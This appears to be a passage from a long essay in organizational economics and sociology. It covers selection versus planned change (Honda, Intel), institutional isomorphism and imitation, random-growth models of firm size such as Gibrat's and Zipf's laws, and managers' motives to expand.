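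So there is fairly good evidence that some core changes put organizations in temporary danger, but the general claim that core change causes organizations to fail is not well supported. Decisions can also matter even when the rate of replacement is high. Lamberg and colleagues (2020) examined 96 firms over 200 years and found that decisions about whether to invest in new technology played a vital part in what became of each firm. An old mill that fails partly because its owners refused to buy a new machine may later appear in the data as a case of replacement.

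### Firms that fail too soon

If a change hurts a firm's performance before improving it, selection can eliminate the firm before the change succeeds. Levinthal and Posen (2007) studied this with a computer simulation in *Myopia of Selection*. Customers judge a firm by its current product, regardless of how good next year's will be. Investors try to look ahead, but they have to judge the future from past and present signs, such as profits and patents.

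Two hypothetical firms both start with a performance of 50. The first makes small improvements and reaches 54, 58, 62 and 66 over the next four years. The second tries something new, falls to 42 and then climbs to 55, 75 and 90. If the weaker firm loses its financing at the end of the first year, the surviving firm is the one that would have ended up worse. This happens because the first year's results, though accurate, were a poor guide to later ones.

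In the simulation, a firm makes many decisions, and the value of each depends on some of the others. A new product may fail, for example, because the sales force is still paid to sell the old one. Each firm keeps the same way of searching for improvements, but its performance varies as it tries things out. Some firms have to carry out a change to learn whether it is any good, while others can judge ideas beforehand and discard the worst, which makes their results steadier. Partway through the search, selection removes firms that are doing badly, and Levinthal and Posen then check how well the firms would have done later.

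Levinthal and Posen found that selection makes fewer errors among firms whose way of searching gives steady results, because the present performance of such firms is a better guide to their future performance. Steady firms can come to dominate the survivors even when their long-run performance is worse on average than that of more erratic firms. Hannan and Freeman had assumed that selection rewards reliability because customers and investors value it, but Levinthal and Posen found that steady firms could gain an advantage without that assumption.

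The result depends on when selection acts and how severe it is. In practice, a firm with cash reserves or patient owners may get through the bad years. Dutta and Radner's cautious firms, which paid out less than they earned, would have had such a reserve. Foresight also helps, because managers who can tell good ideas from bad ones before trying them will have fewer bad years.

### Honda's small motorcycles

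To tell whether a particular change was planned, researchers need to know what people intended at the time, which official accounts may not show. In 1985, the management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters proposed calling a strategy emergent if it is a consistent pattern in an organization's actions that nobody intended beforehand. People may have a reason for every step without having planned the pattern.

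The best-known example is Honda. British companies' share of the American motorcycle market fell from 49 percent in 1959 to 9 percent in 1973, and the British government hired the Boston Consulting Group to explain why. In its 1975 report, the firm pointed to the low costs that Japanese companies had achieved by making huge numbers of small motorcycles for their home market. Business schools taught that Honda had followed a plan, using its low costs to sell small, cheap machines to first-time American riders and then moving up to larger ones.

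Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, interviewed six of the Honda executives responsible for entering the American market, and in 1984 published a very different story. They had arrived in 1959 with little money and no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something. They expected to do best with their larger motorcycles, since Americans liked big machines. But Americans also rode farther and faster than the Japanese, and by the spring of 1960 the larger models were leaking oil and wearing out their clutches. The managers had been using Honda's smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub, for errands around Los Angeles. People noticed it, and a buyer from Sears called. The managers had feared that the Super Cub would spoil Honda's image, but once the larger models were breaking down, they had little choice but to sell it. By 1964, nearly half of the motorcycles sold in the United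 States were Hondas.

Pascale's account has weaknesses too. The executives were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and the consultants were right that Honda had low costs. It sold 285,000 motorcycles in 1959, of which 168,000 were Super Cubs. Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, replied that it was meant to advise the British industry on what to do next, not to reconstruct what Honda's managers had been thinking. Pascale's interviews explain how the Super Cub got into the shops, and Honda's low costs help to explain why it sold so well there.

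Managers deliberately chose to sell the small machine and expected it to help. But the wider strategy of winning over new riders with small motorcycles emerged from their response to a failure. This was adaptation by trial and error, and it required managers willing to drop their first idea. That may have been easier for a new office with few routines than for an established company, as the 1984 theory would predict.

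### Intel's memory chips

Intel was an established company when it left the business its founders had built it on. It had sold memory chips since its early years, and in 1974 it had more than 80 percent of the market for DRAM, the main kind. By 1984 Japanese competitors had reduced its share to less than 2 percent. In 1985 Gordon Moore, the chief executive, and Andrew Grove, the president, decided to stop making DRAMs and concentrate on microprocessors. People often describe this as a brave decision by two leaders.

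Robert Burgelman, who studied Intel from the inside, showed in 1994 that much of its exit from DRAMs had already happened. Intel's factories could process only a limited number of wafers, the thin discs of silicon from which chips are cut. Finance and production managers divided this capacity among products by a rule that favored those with the highest profit per wafer. As competition pushed down the price of DRAMs, the rule led managers to give more and more of it to microprocessors.

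A rule that gives production capacity first to the products that earn the most per wafer can take a chip company out of a business without any manager deciding that it should leave. Suppose managers apply this rule every month at a company that can process 10,000 wafers a month, and microprocessors earn more per wafer than memory chips. At first, meeting demand for microprocessors takes only 4,000 wafers, so the other 6,000 go to memory. If that demand grows by 25 percent a year, microprocessors take about 9,770 wafers after four years, and memory's share of production falls from 60 percent to about 2 percent.

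Intel's managers had deliberately adopted the rule to make the factories more profitable, not to get out of memory chips. Intel, an established company, adapted as the rule selected among its products. It changed a core feature and survived. A rule based on present profit has the same weakness as Levinthal and Posen's selection, because it can deny resources to a new product that needs several years to become profitable.

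Moore and Grove's decision still mattered, because the rule covered only production. When they made it, Intel was spending about a third of its research budget on memory chips, although these chips brought in little of its revenue. The rule compared products by profit per wafer, and the next generation of DRAMs was still in development and had no profit to compare, so somebody had to decide that Intel was no longer a memory company to end that work.

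## How much of the sameness comes from imitation and outside pressure?

Intel's managers moved factory space to microprocessors because microprocessors earned more, but organizations also adopt practices whose effect on costs or sales nobody has checked. The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan built a theory around this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many departments, written rules and job descriptions reflect shared beliefs, which they called myths, about what a proper organization looks like. An organization that fits these beliefs gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as appropriate, and this makes it easier to get money and survive. Earlier researchers had explained the spread of such structures by the need to coordinate large and complicated work.

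Practices that make an organization look proper may get in the way of its work. Suppose a hospital sets up a planning department because its funders think every well-run hospital has one. If the plans interfere with treating patients, the hospital can keep the department and ignore the plans. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In 1994, for example, James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that many large American companies had adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them.

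### One certificate, four reasons

The best-known version of the theory came from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two young sociologists at Yale. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that in 1979 Powell saw from his office window students in jeans and bright colors hurry into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. He and DiMaggio had both studied fields in which varied organizations had grown alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they asked why this happens so often and answered that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force that makes organizations bureaucratic.

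"The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983) uses the term institutional isomorphism for growing similarity among organizations through coercion, imitation or shared professional norms. It occurs within a field, which includes an industry's suppliers, customers and regulators as well as the competing firms.

- Coercive isomorphism comes from the law or from someone the organization depends on, such as a government or a large customer.
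- Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell what works copy organizations that seem to know.
- Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People with the same training take the same ideas about good practice to every employer.

Competitive isomorphism, by contrast, makes firms alike through selection, because those without some useful feature fail or shrink. Any of the four processes could explain why most manufacturers in an industry hold the same quality certificate.

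| Process | Why most manufacturers have the certificate |
|---|---|
| Coercive | A carmaker refuses to buy parts from suppliers without one |
| Mimetic | The leading manufacturers have one, and nobody is sure what makes a factory good |
| Normative | Quality managers learned in their training that a proper factory has one |
| Competitive | Factories without one made more defective goods and closed |

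The pressures often occur together. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants working at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government money the station relied on. WNET had reason not to annoy its critics in Washington, which is coercive pressure. It was also unsure what to do, and its consultants recommended replacing its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. Harrison writes that WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

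Forty years later, Powell (2023) summarized the theory in 75 words in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*. He accepted that competition makes firms alike, as Hannan and Freeman had argued, where competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense. The other three processes matter where selection is weaker and the field is well organized. Weaker selection may be quite common, since the studies of productivity found that better manufacturers grow only a little faster than worse ones.

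As with the Washington office, imitation can make the certificate common even if it doesn't help factories survive and the managers who got it didn't think it looked useful. This explanation is less distinct from selection when legitimacy brings in money. If banks lend only to certified factories, the others may fail, and selection favors the certificate even though it doesn't improve quality.

### Civil servants, divisions and savings banks

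Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested these ideas in 1983 using the records of 167 American cities from 1880 to 1935. Reformers wanted cities to hire staff by examination instead of rewarding party supporters. Where a state required the change, its cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread slowly, and the reasons for adopting it seem to have changed over time. Local conditions, such as a city's size and its share of immigrants, helped to predict which cities would reform early but predicted very little among late adopters. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the first cities had reformed to deal with problems of their own, while the later ones did so because a modern city was supposed to have a civil service.

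The evidence for the early cities is direct, but the conclusion about the later ones rests on the disappearance of a correlation, which could have other causes. For example, once most large cities with many immigrants had reformed, the remaining cities may have been too similar for their differences to predict much.

Neil Fligstein's 1985 study traced the spread of the multidivisional form, in which each division of a company runs one product line or region and headquarters judges the results. Almost none of the largest American companies had this structure in the 1920s, but more than four-fifths had it by 1979. Fligstein followed the hundred largest companies decade by decade and found that a company was more likely to adopt the form if it sold several kinds of product, if its president had come up through sales or finance, or if others in its industry already had it. The first result fits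 planning, since a company with many products has more use for divisions. The second suggests that the structure suited the people in power, and only the third points to imitation. Because Fligstein measured all three factors, he could show that the structure spread for at least three separate reasons.

Haveman's *Follow the Leader* (1993) studied whom organizations copy, using California savings and loan associations that were moving into new markets. It found that an association was more likely to enter a market if large and profitable associations were already there, until the market became crowded enough to put newcomers off. Mimetic isomorphism predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if managers treated a profitable rival's presence as evidence that there was money to be made.

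### How strong are the pressures?

*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, a 2007 draft analysis by Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander, combines 234 correlations from 51 such studies. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

| Relationship | Average correlation | Variation accounted for |
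|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and similarity | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Mimetic pressure and similarity | 0.09 | 0.7% |
| Normative pressure and similarity | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| Similarity and performance | 0.23 | 5.4% |

All three pressures have weak effects on average. Their figures are too close to support a ranking, although Heugens and Lander describe imitation as the strongest. The effects also differ widely between settings. For coercion, Heugens and Lander estimate that the true correlation is between −0.16 and 0.30 in 80 percent of cases, so in some settings more pressure goes with less similarity. The pressures had more effect on public organizations than on private ones and less effect in the United States than elsewhere, which suggests that their effect on American companies is weaker than average.

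Studies that measured organizations at a single point in time found stronger effects than those that followed them over time. Later studies also found stronger effects than earlier ones. Heugens and Lander suspect that once the theory was well established, results that contradicted it became harder to publish. If they are right, even these small averages may be too high.

They also separated three kinds of imitation that Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner distinguished in 1997. A firm may copy what many others do, what large or successful firms do, or what seems to have turned out well. For companies' strategies, the correlation was 0.08 for copying what is common, 0.07 for copying large or successful firms, and 0.01 for copying what turned out well. The last figure comes from only ten correlations. If it is roughly right, firms pay more attention to how many others have adopted a practice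 than to how well it worked for them.

The published version, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), also concludes that the surrounding social structure influences organizations only weakly. It reports that conformity improves both an organization's reputation and its substantive performance. But conformity and performance could be correlated without any such benefit. If other firms copy the profitable ones, profitable firms will resemble the rest of the industry even when the practices they share are useless.

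Two studies of particular practices give a less favorable picture. In 1997 Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell examined how American hospitals adopted total quality management, a program for reducing errors and waste. Early adopters tended to fit the program to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version, which helped their legitimacy more than their efficiency. Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein reported in 2000 that large companies associated with popular management techniques did not perform better financially, but were more admired and paid their chief executives more. Chief executives may therefore benefit from adopting a technique even if it does not improve the company's financial performance.

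### Umbrellas in the rain

The German sociologist Max Weber, whose phrase "iron cage" gave the 1983 article its title, pointed out that people who all open umbrellas when it starts to rain are not imitating one another. Firms can also act alike without imitation. If a machine becomes cheaper every year, large factories will buy it first and small ones later, so each purchase will follow a growing number of earlier ones. A researcher who knows only the purchase dates could easily mistake this for imitation.

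Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein made a related complaint in 1999, after reviewing how researchers had used the 1983 article in leading journals. Researchers had paid most attention to imitation and often left out coercion and professional norms. Any of the three could cause a practice to spread from firm to firm, but researchers had often credited imitation without measuring the other two. After reviewing four decades of research in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson write that the causal links between the spread of practices and growing similarity still need examining.

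Better evidence comes from how a practice spreads. In the 1980s many American companies defended themselves against hostile takeovers with "poison pills," which make a company very expensive to buy against its board's wishes. Many also adopted "golden parachutes," large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve found in 1997 that the pills spread quickly between companies that shared directors, while the parachutes spread more slowly, mainly between companies in the same area. Fear of takeovers may explain why companies wanted protection, but contact between companies better explains why two responses to the same threat spread differently.

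Even when firms clearly copy, they may have good reason to. In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how careful people can come to follow a crowd. Suppose firms choose one after another between two software systems, A and B, and have no idea at first which is better. Each manager runs a trial that points to the better system 70 percent of the time, and can see what earlier firms chose but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, managers follow their own trial.

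If the first two firms choose A, a third manager whose trial favors B should still choose A, because two trials outweigh one. The fourth manager learns nothing from the third one's choice and is in the same position, so every later firm chooses A as well. If the first two firms choose differently, their trials cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that the industry settles on the worse system is

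0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 16 percent.

A manager who ignored what other firms chose would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so copying them is sensible. But a hundred firms with the same system may have chosen it on the evidence of only two trials.

Such copying is deliberate strategy, because the managers expect it to serve their goals. DiMaggio and Powell used the term "mimetic" for both planned copying, as when a manager hires consultants to compare the firm with its competitors, and unplanned copying, as when a firm gradually picks up a competitor's habits as employees change jobs.

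An experiment can separate the effect of pressure from that of performance more cleanly, because the researcher controls what people know. Cantarelli and Mele asked public employees to choose between two systems that performed equally well. The employees tended to choose the one that came with a coercive, mimetic or normative prompt. Following a prompt does no harm when the options are equal, but the employees also tended to follow it when they read that the favored system was worse. The tendency disappeared when they had to work out from numbers that it was worse. So pressure can lead people to a choice they have reason to think is bad, although the experiment tested individuals, not boards that must deal with the results.

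In his 2023 lecture, Powell imagined how he would review the article if it arrived today. He thought coercive isomorphism sounded much like an older idea, resource dependence, which holds that organizations give in to whoever controls what they need. He also wanted an account of how practices lose their influence and of what happens when the three pressures conflict, as when two groups of professionals want different things. He now found the article's opening question, why organizations are so similar, catchy but exaggerated. He asked which practices never become standard. Studies of practices that did spread leave these out, so they probably make conformity look more common than it is.

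### A fast channel for good and bad practices

Imitation can provide the inheritance that Yudkowsky found missing in corporations, and consultants may help organizations copy each other fairly exactly. DiMaggio and Powell wrote that consulting firms spread "a few organizational models throughout the land."

Copying can also work much faster than selection. In the example of the Washington offices, selection alone took about 48 years to raise a trait's share from 40 to 90 percent. Suppose instead that the trait doesn't affect survival, but each year every firm without it looks at one other firm at random and, if that firm has the trait, copies it half the time. The share then passes 90 percent in 5 years.

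Copying of this kind spreads harmful traits almost as fast. If the trait doubled the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent, its share would still pass 90 percent in 6 years, as long as no firm dropped it. Selection would work against the trait, but too slowly to stop it. Firms that copied only what had visibly succeeded would do better, but they would need time to notice the harm, because 90 percent of the firms with the trait survive any given year. Copying success doesn't always help, either. In Vega-Redondo's model, firms that copy the highest earner compete away all their profits.

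Firms can most easily copy what they can see. A rival can find out that a company has divisions, a quality certificate or a growth target, but has much more trouble learning the routines that make a factory run well, as Winter pointed out. Decoupling can make firms' formal structures even more alike than their practices, since a firm can adopt a program in name without changing its daily work. Imitation therefore probably explains why firms share formal structures and announced goals better than it explains how well they perform.

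## Do firms grow because they plan to?

A company can copy a rival's growth target and still not grow. Most firms stay small, while a few come to employ hundreds of thousands of people. In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that firms come to differ this much in size by chance, which is a simpler explanation than that the managers of the largest firms planned their growth.

### A thousand firms and a coin

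Under Gibrat's law, a firm's proportional growth rate does not depend on its size. A firm with 10 employees is as likely to grow by 20 percent next year as one with 10,000. Gibrat's model also assumes that a firm's growth in one year does not help to predict its growth in the next, and that firms do not affect one another (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1996, *Scaling behavior in economics*).

If a firm starts at size *S*₀ and multiplies its size by *g*₁ in the first year, *g*₂ in the second and so on, its size after *t* years is

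*S*ₜ = *S*₀ × *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₜ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *S*ₜ = ln *S*₀ + ln *g*₁ + ln *g*₂ + … + ln *g*ₜ.

A sum of many independent random amounts approximately follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The logarithm of a firm's size is therefore roughly normal, and size itself has a lognormal distribution, with many small firms and a long tail of large ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, each starts with 100 employees and tosses a coin every year. A firm multiplies its size by 1.2 if the coin lands heads and divides it by 1.2 if it lands tails. Each toss raises or lowers log size by ln 1.2, or about 0.182, so after 25 years the standard deviation of log size is 0.182 × √25 ≈ 0.91. In a lognormal distribution with that spread, the largest 1 percent of firms are at least exp(2.33 × 0.91) ≈ 8 times as large as the median firm. The median firm still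 has about 100 employees, but around seven firms have more than 1,000, and the largest tenth employ more than a third of all the workers. These differences arose by chance, without any strategy, but someone who interviewed the heads of the seven largest firms could easily attribute their growth to skill.

Growth can be random in this sense even when managers plan it. All 1,000 managers might have aimed to grow by 20 percent every year, with events such as a strike, a new customer or a rival's mistake determining which half succeeded each time. Their plans would help to explain why firms grow at all. But if they all tried equally hard, their effort could not explain why some firms became larger than others.

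### What a minimum size does

Gibrat's model cannot be complete, because firm sizes in it grow ever more unequal. After 100 years of coin tosses, each of the largest 1 percent of firms would be at least 70 times the size of the median firm. Yet Amaral and colleagues found that the distribution of sales among publicly traded American manufacturers hardly changed between 1974 and 1993. To explain this, they point to new firms entering and old ones disappearing, which Gibrat left out.

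Several economists have shown that random growth settles into a stable pattern once a model includes new firms, closures or a minimum size. Large firms then follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

share of firms with size of at least *s* = (*s*₀/*s*)^α,

where *s*₀ is the minimum size. When the exponent α is 1, the pattern is called Zipf's law, and firms with at least 1,000 employees are a tenth as common as firms with at least 100.

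Xavier Gabaix used a minimum size to explain Zipf's law for cities in 1999, and the coin-tossing firms can illustrate how it works. Change the odds so that each year 5 firms in 11 multiply their size by 1.2 and 6 in 11 divide it by 1.2. These odds keep a firm's expected size the same from one year to the next. A firm that is already at the minimum and would have to shrink closes instead, and a new firm of the minimum size replaces it. The distribution stops changing when as many firms move up from each size to the next as move down:

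(5/11) × number of firms at one size = (6/11) × number at the next size up.

The next size up is 1.2 times as large and has 1/1.2 as many firms, so the number of firms is inversely proportional to size, which is Zipf's law. The exponent, α, depends on the odds that a firm grows. If only 4 firms in 10 grew each year, α would be ln(6/4)/ln 1.2 ≈ 2.2, and firms ten times as large would be about 170 times as rare.

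Herbert Simon and his co-authors had used new firms for the same purpose in the 1950s. In Simon's model, α is 1/(1 − *n*), where *n* is the share of an industry's growth that comes from new firms. If new firms supply 10 percent of the growth, α is about 1.1. Differences in age can also produce a power law, as William Reed showed in 2001. *A new approach to business fluctuations* explains that if firms obey Gibrat's law but have been growing for random lengths of time, so that many are young and few are old, their sizes follow a power law at both ends instead of a lognormal curve.

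Selection can also produce a power law in the sizes of the largest firms, as it does in a model Erzo Luttmer published in 2007. In the model, firms' productivity changes at random, unsuccessful firms close, and new firms imperfectly imitate existing ones. Luttmer interpreted an exponent close to 1 as a sign that starting a firm is expensive, imitation is difficult, or both.

### Counting American firms

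Most early studies of firm size used data on large or publicly traded companies. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) instead used census counts of nearly all American firms with employees in 1997. There were 190,236 firms with 41 to 121 employees, 53,513 with 122 to 364, and 14,903 with 365 to 1,093. Each class covers firms about three times as large as the one before and has roughly a third as many, as Zipf's law predicts. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the counts had a slope of −1.008.

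The law fits small firms much worse. If it held from one employee upward, 20 percent of firms would have at least five employees, but 45 percent of firms in the census did. A straight line can also appear to fit a dozen size classes well when the true distribution is lognormal. In *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) therefore used maximum likelihood, a method for finding the curve that makes the observed data most probable. They applied it to the individual records of millions of firms in five census years between 1982 and 2012.

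The lognormal curve fitted better than the Pareto in every year, even among most groups of very large firms. The best Pareto curve had an exponent of about 0.6, which is implausible because it would make the average firm size infinite. The published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023), concludes that the best description of firm size is a lognormal variable multiplied by a Pareto variable with an exponent other than 1.

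This correction matters to economists who want to know how far the troubles of one huge company can affect the whole economy. It doesn't show whether such companies planned their growth, because random growth can produce either curve, and Luttmer's model produces a power law from selection and imitation. Axtell himself complained that the usual random-growth models explain the pattern without using any economic variables. We have to follow individual firms over time to learn why they grow.

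### Where chance falls short

Testing Gibrat's law is difficult because firms that do badly disappear from the data. If 50 small firms grow by 20 percent, another 50 shrink by 20 percent, and 20 of the shrinking firms close, the 80 survivors will have grown by 5 percent on average. Large firms with the same mix of growth rates might all survive, and their average growth would be zero. A researcher who looked only at survivors would wrongly conclude that small firms grow faster.

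Evans (1987) allowed for this in a study of firms in 100 American manufacturing industries, and still found that smaller and younger firms grew faster. Growth depended less on size among larger firms, so Gibrat's law described them better. Sutton (1997) reviewed this research in *Gibrat's Legacy* and found that, in many studies, small and young firms were more likely to fail, but those that survived grew faster. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik report that Gibrat's law tended to hold for small service businesses in the Netherlands but not in Italy.

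The law also implies that growth is equally variable in small and large firms. In 1996 Michael Stanley and his co-authors reported in *Nature* that it is much steadier in large ones. Amaral and colleagues, who extended that work, found that the standard deviation of yearly growth is proportional to *S*^−0.2, where *S* is a firm's sales. If one firm's sales are 100 times another's, its growth is therefore about 40 percent as variable. If the larger firm were made up of small, equal and independent businesses, the exponent would be −0.5 and its growth would be 10 percent as variable as the smaller firm's. The parts of a large firm evidently tend to do well or badly together, perhaps because they share managers or customers.

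Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues (2018), in *Growth volatility and size*, found that the exponent relating growth volatility to firm size averaged −0.18 across many countries. Newer data suggest that the exponent differs between small and large firms. Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, studied French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. Among firms with sales below about €350,000, the exponent was close to −0.5, as if a growing firm were adding independent businesses. Among larger firms, growth became only slightly steadier with size. They also found that the correlation between size and productivity averaged only about 0.2, so the largest French manufacturers were often not the most productive.

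More firms stay almost the same size from year to year than a normal curve predicts, and more change dramatically, so the distribution of yearly growth rates looks like a tent on a logarithmic scale. Economists and physicists have tried to explain this by treating a firm as a collection of smaller units of unequal size. In *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) found that such models do not match the data. Even after they adjusted for how variable each firm's growth usually is, extreme changes were still too common for a normal curve.

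These results rule out the simplest chance explanation, but a more complicated one could fit most of them. For example, large firms can grow more steadily without anyone having planned it. Evidence that firms differ in lasting ways from the start is a more serious challenge to explanations based on chance.

### Differences at birth

New companies in the same industry have different prospects when they open, so their later size does not depend only on luck after opening. *The Nature of Firm Growth* (Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley, 2021) shows this using records of nearly all private American employers. The method is clearest in an earlier draft with the same title (Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk, 2019), which compares each business with others that opened in the same year and the same narrow industry.

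Among these businesses, the correlation between log employment in the first year and at age ten was 0.55. By age nineteen it had fallen only to 0.44. If the effects of luck faded and businesses did not otherwise differ, the correlation would keep falling toward zero. The leveling off suggests that each business tends toward a size of its own.

Pugsley and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a firm's size depends partly on a growth path fixed before it opens and partly on later shocks. The paths account for about 85 percent of the variation in log employment in the first year, about 40 percent at age twenty, and 35 percent among very old firms. Under Gibrat's law, a firm that doubles in size by luck stays twice as large on average. But in the fitted model, even a long-lasting shock loses half its effect in about 18 years.

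Fast-growing startups have become less common since the mid-1980s, and firms born before then grew more with age than firms born later. If luck had worsened for all firms, older firms would have slowed at the same time, so the decline seems to come from a change in the kinds of firms people were starting.

The statistical model does not identify what these early differences are. They could include a better location, a technology that works at large scale or a more ambitious founder. The model may also describe young firms better than giant ones, since Pugsley and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the very largest firms may require shocks that never fade.

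Lasting differences between firms also make selection more effective. In their economic model, many firms with little potential close in their first years, which leaves workers and customers for firms with more potential. Selection had much less effect when the model included only the later shocks and not the founding differences.

### Owners who want to stay small

Many founders never intend to build a large company. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting businesses in 2005 and 2006. Given a choice between a business "as large as possible" and one they could manage themselves or with a few key employees, only 24 percent chose the first. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years.

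About half of the founders gave reasons for starting a business other than money or a business idea, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. About a third mentioned income. These motives suit the kinds of business most of them were starting. Two-thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees are in just 40 of 294 industries, and typical owners include plumbers, lawyers, dentists and restaurateurs. A new plumber usually offers the same service as other plumbers nearby and does not expect to change the market.

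Most small firms stay small. Hurst and Pugsley found that among firms founded in 2004 that survived until 2008, 42 percent had added employees since 2005, but fewer than 4 percent had added more than ten. Many owners chose this. A model that attributes small size only to bad luck, low productivity or a lack of loans leaves out the possibility that the owner was content with the firm's size.

The survey is limited evidence of what owners want, because the question allowed only two answers and an owner who expects to fail at expansion may say she wants a small business. Job growth depends heavily on exceptional firms. Discussing Hurst and Pugsley's research, the economist John Haltiwanger emphasized that even industries full of small firms contain many large ones. In retailing, a small number of firms created most of the new jobs.

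Among the 162 surveyed businesses that still had revenue in 2010, 28 percent of founders had originally wanted their business to be as large as possible, compared with 24 percent of the whole sample. With so few businesses, this difference could easily be chance. Selection by survival alone therefore did little in the first four years to make ambitious founders more common.

### Managers who want to expand

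Hired managers usually decide whether a large company expands, and economists have given several reasons why they might favor expansion. Edith Penrose, Alchian's critic, offered one in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Building a new factory takes a lot of managers' time, but running it takes less once the work is routine. This leaves managers with spare time and knowledge, and another expansion is often the best use of both. The firm can grow only so fast, because new managers need time to learn how to work with the old ones. In Penrose's account, managers expand because they expect a profit, and need not value size for its own sake.

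William Baumol suggested in the same year that managers of large companies pursue sales once profits are high enough to satisfy the shareholders. Suppose a company can sell *q* million units at 20 − *q* dollars each, and each unit costs $4 to make. Its profit is highest at 8 million units, where it earns $64 million on sales of $96 million. If the shareholders are content with $60 million, the managers can sell 10 million units and raise sales to $100 million. If the shareholders insist on $63 million, the managers can sell no more than 9 million units.

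Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers care about the rate of growth, since a growing company offers them more pay, status and chances of promotion. But if they spend so much on growth that dividends and the share price fall, someone may buy the company and replace them.

In 1986 the American economist Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off if managers paid this money out, but doing so leaves the managers in charge of less. His main example was the oil industry, which had a great deal of cash after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration that earned poor returns, and they bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen recommended that companies with large free cash flow take on debt,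 because managers would then have to pay out cash as interest.

Managers who keep money in the company may also be helping it survive, as the managers of Dutta and Radner's cautious firms do. Selection could therefore favor keeping money in the company, the habit that Jensen wanted debt to curb.

### Lawsuits, mergers and pay

Companies with plenty of cash often have good investment opportunities too, so their spending does not prove that managers like to expand. In 1994 Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer avoided this problem by studying eleven companies that received large sums from lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, yet managers kept most of it in the company and often spent it on acquisitions. The three economists concluded that managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in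 charge. Eleven companies are too few to establish how common this behavior is, but they provide unusually direct evidence that it is deliberate.

Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated in 2005 that shareholders of American companies that bought others between 1998 and 2001 lost about $240 billion when the companies announced the deals, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. Without 87 of those deals, shareholders would have gained overall, so most of the acquisitions were not obviously bad for them. Managers may also have made the 87 bad deals because they overestimated what they could do with the companies they bought, rather than because they wanted to run something bigger.

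Pay may give managers a motive to pursue growth. As a rough rule, a company twice as large as another pays its chief executive 20 to 25 percent more. But Gabaix and Augustin Landier showed in 2008 that this could happen without any reward for growth. A slightly better manager is worth more to a larger company, so large companies outbid small ones for the best people. Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen provided better evidence of a reward in 2001 by following the same banks through mergers. The chief executive's pay usually rose after a bank bought another, even if the merger had reduced the bank's share price.

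Other managers seem to prefer an easier life. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied state laws that protected American companies from hostile takeovers. After the laws passed, protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their workers' wages rose. If managers had wanted to expand and only the fear of a takeover had held them back, the companies should have grown instead. The desire to expand therefore looks strongest where managers have spare cash or expect to be paid for expanding, and not all managers share it.

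### Ambition in large firms

Even if few founders are ambitious, most large firms may have had ambitious founders. If Hurst and Pugsley's survey is a good guide, about 24,000 of every 100,000 new businesses have owners who want them to be as large as possible. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of these and 0.1 percent of the rest became large, 240 large firms, or about three-quarters of the total, would have had ambitious founders, and 76 would not. Yet 99 percent of the ambitious founders would have failed to build a large firm. Ambition would explain much about the large firms as a group, but chance and other differences at founding would determine which ambitious founders succeeded.

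Size may also protect a firm once it has grown. Anyadike-Danes and Hart (2018), in *All grown up?*, followed 239,000 British firms born in 1998, 90 percent of which had closed by age fifteen. Among the survivors, firms with more than five employees were half as likely to close in the following year as smaller ones. If size itself protected them, selection would favor growth whatever the owner's reasons for it. But the larger firms may have both grown and survived because they were better run.

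Hyatt, Mukoyama and Sager (2022), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, found that the average American firm grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly because very large firms added establishments, such as stores and offices. Somebody has to decide to open or buy each one, so this growth was deliberate at every step, even if luck helped determine which firms could afford it. The growth also matters for politics, because large firms are much more likely to lobby.

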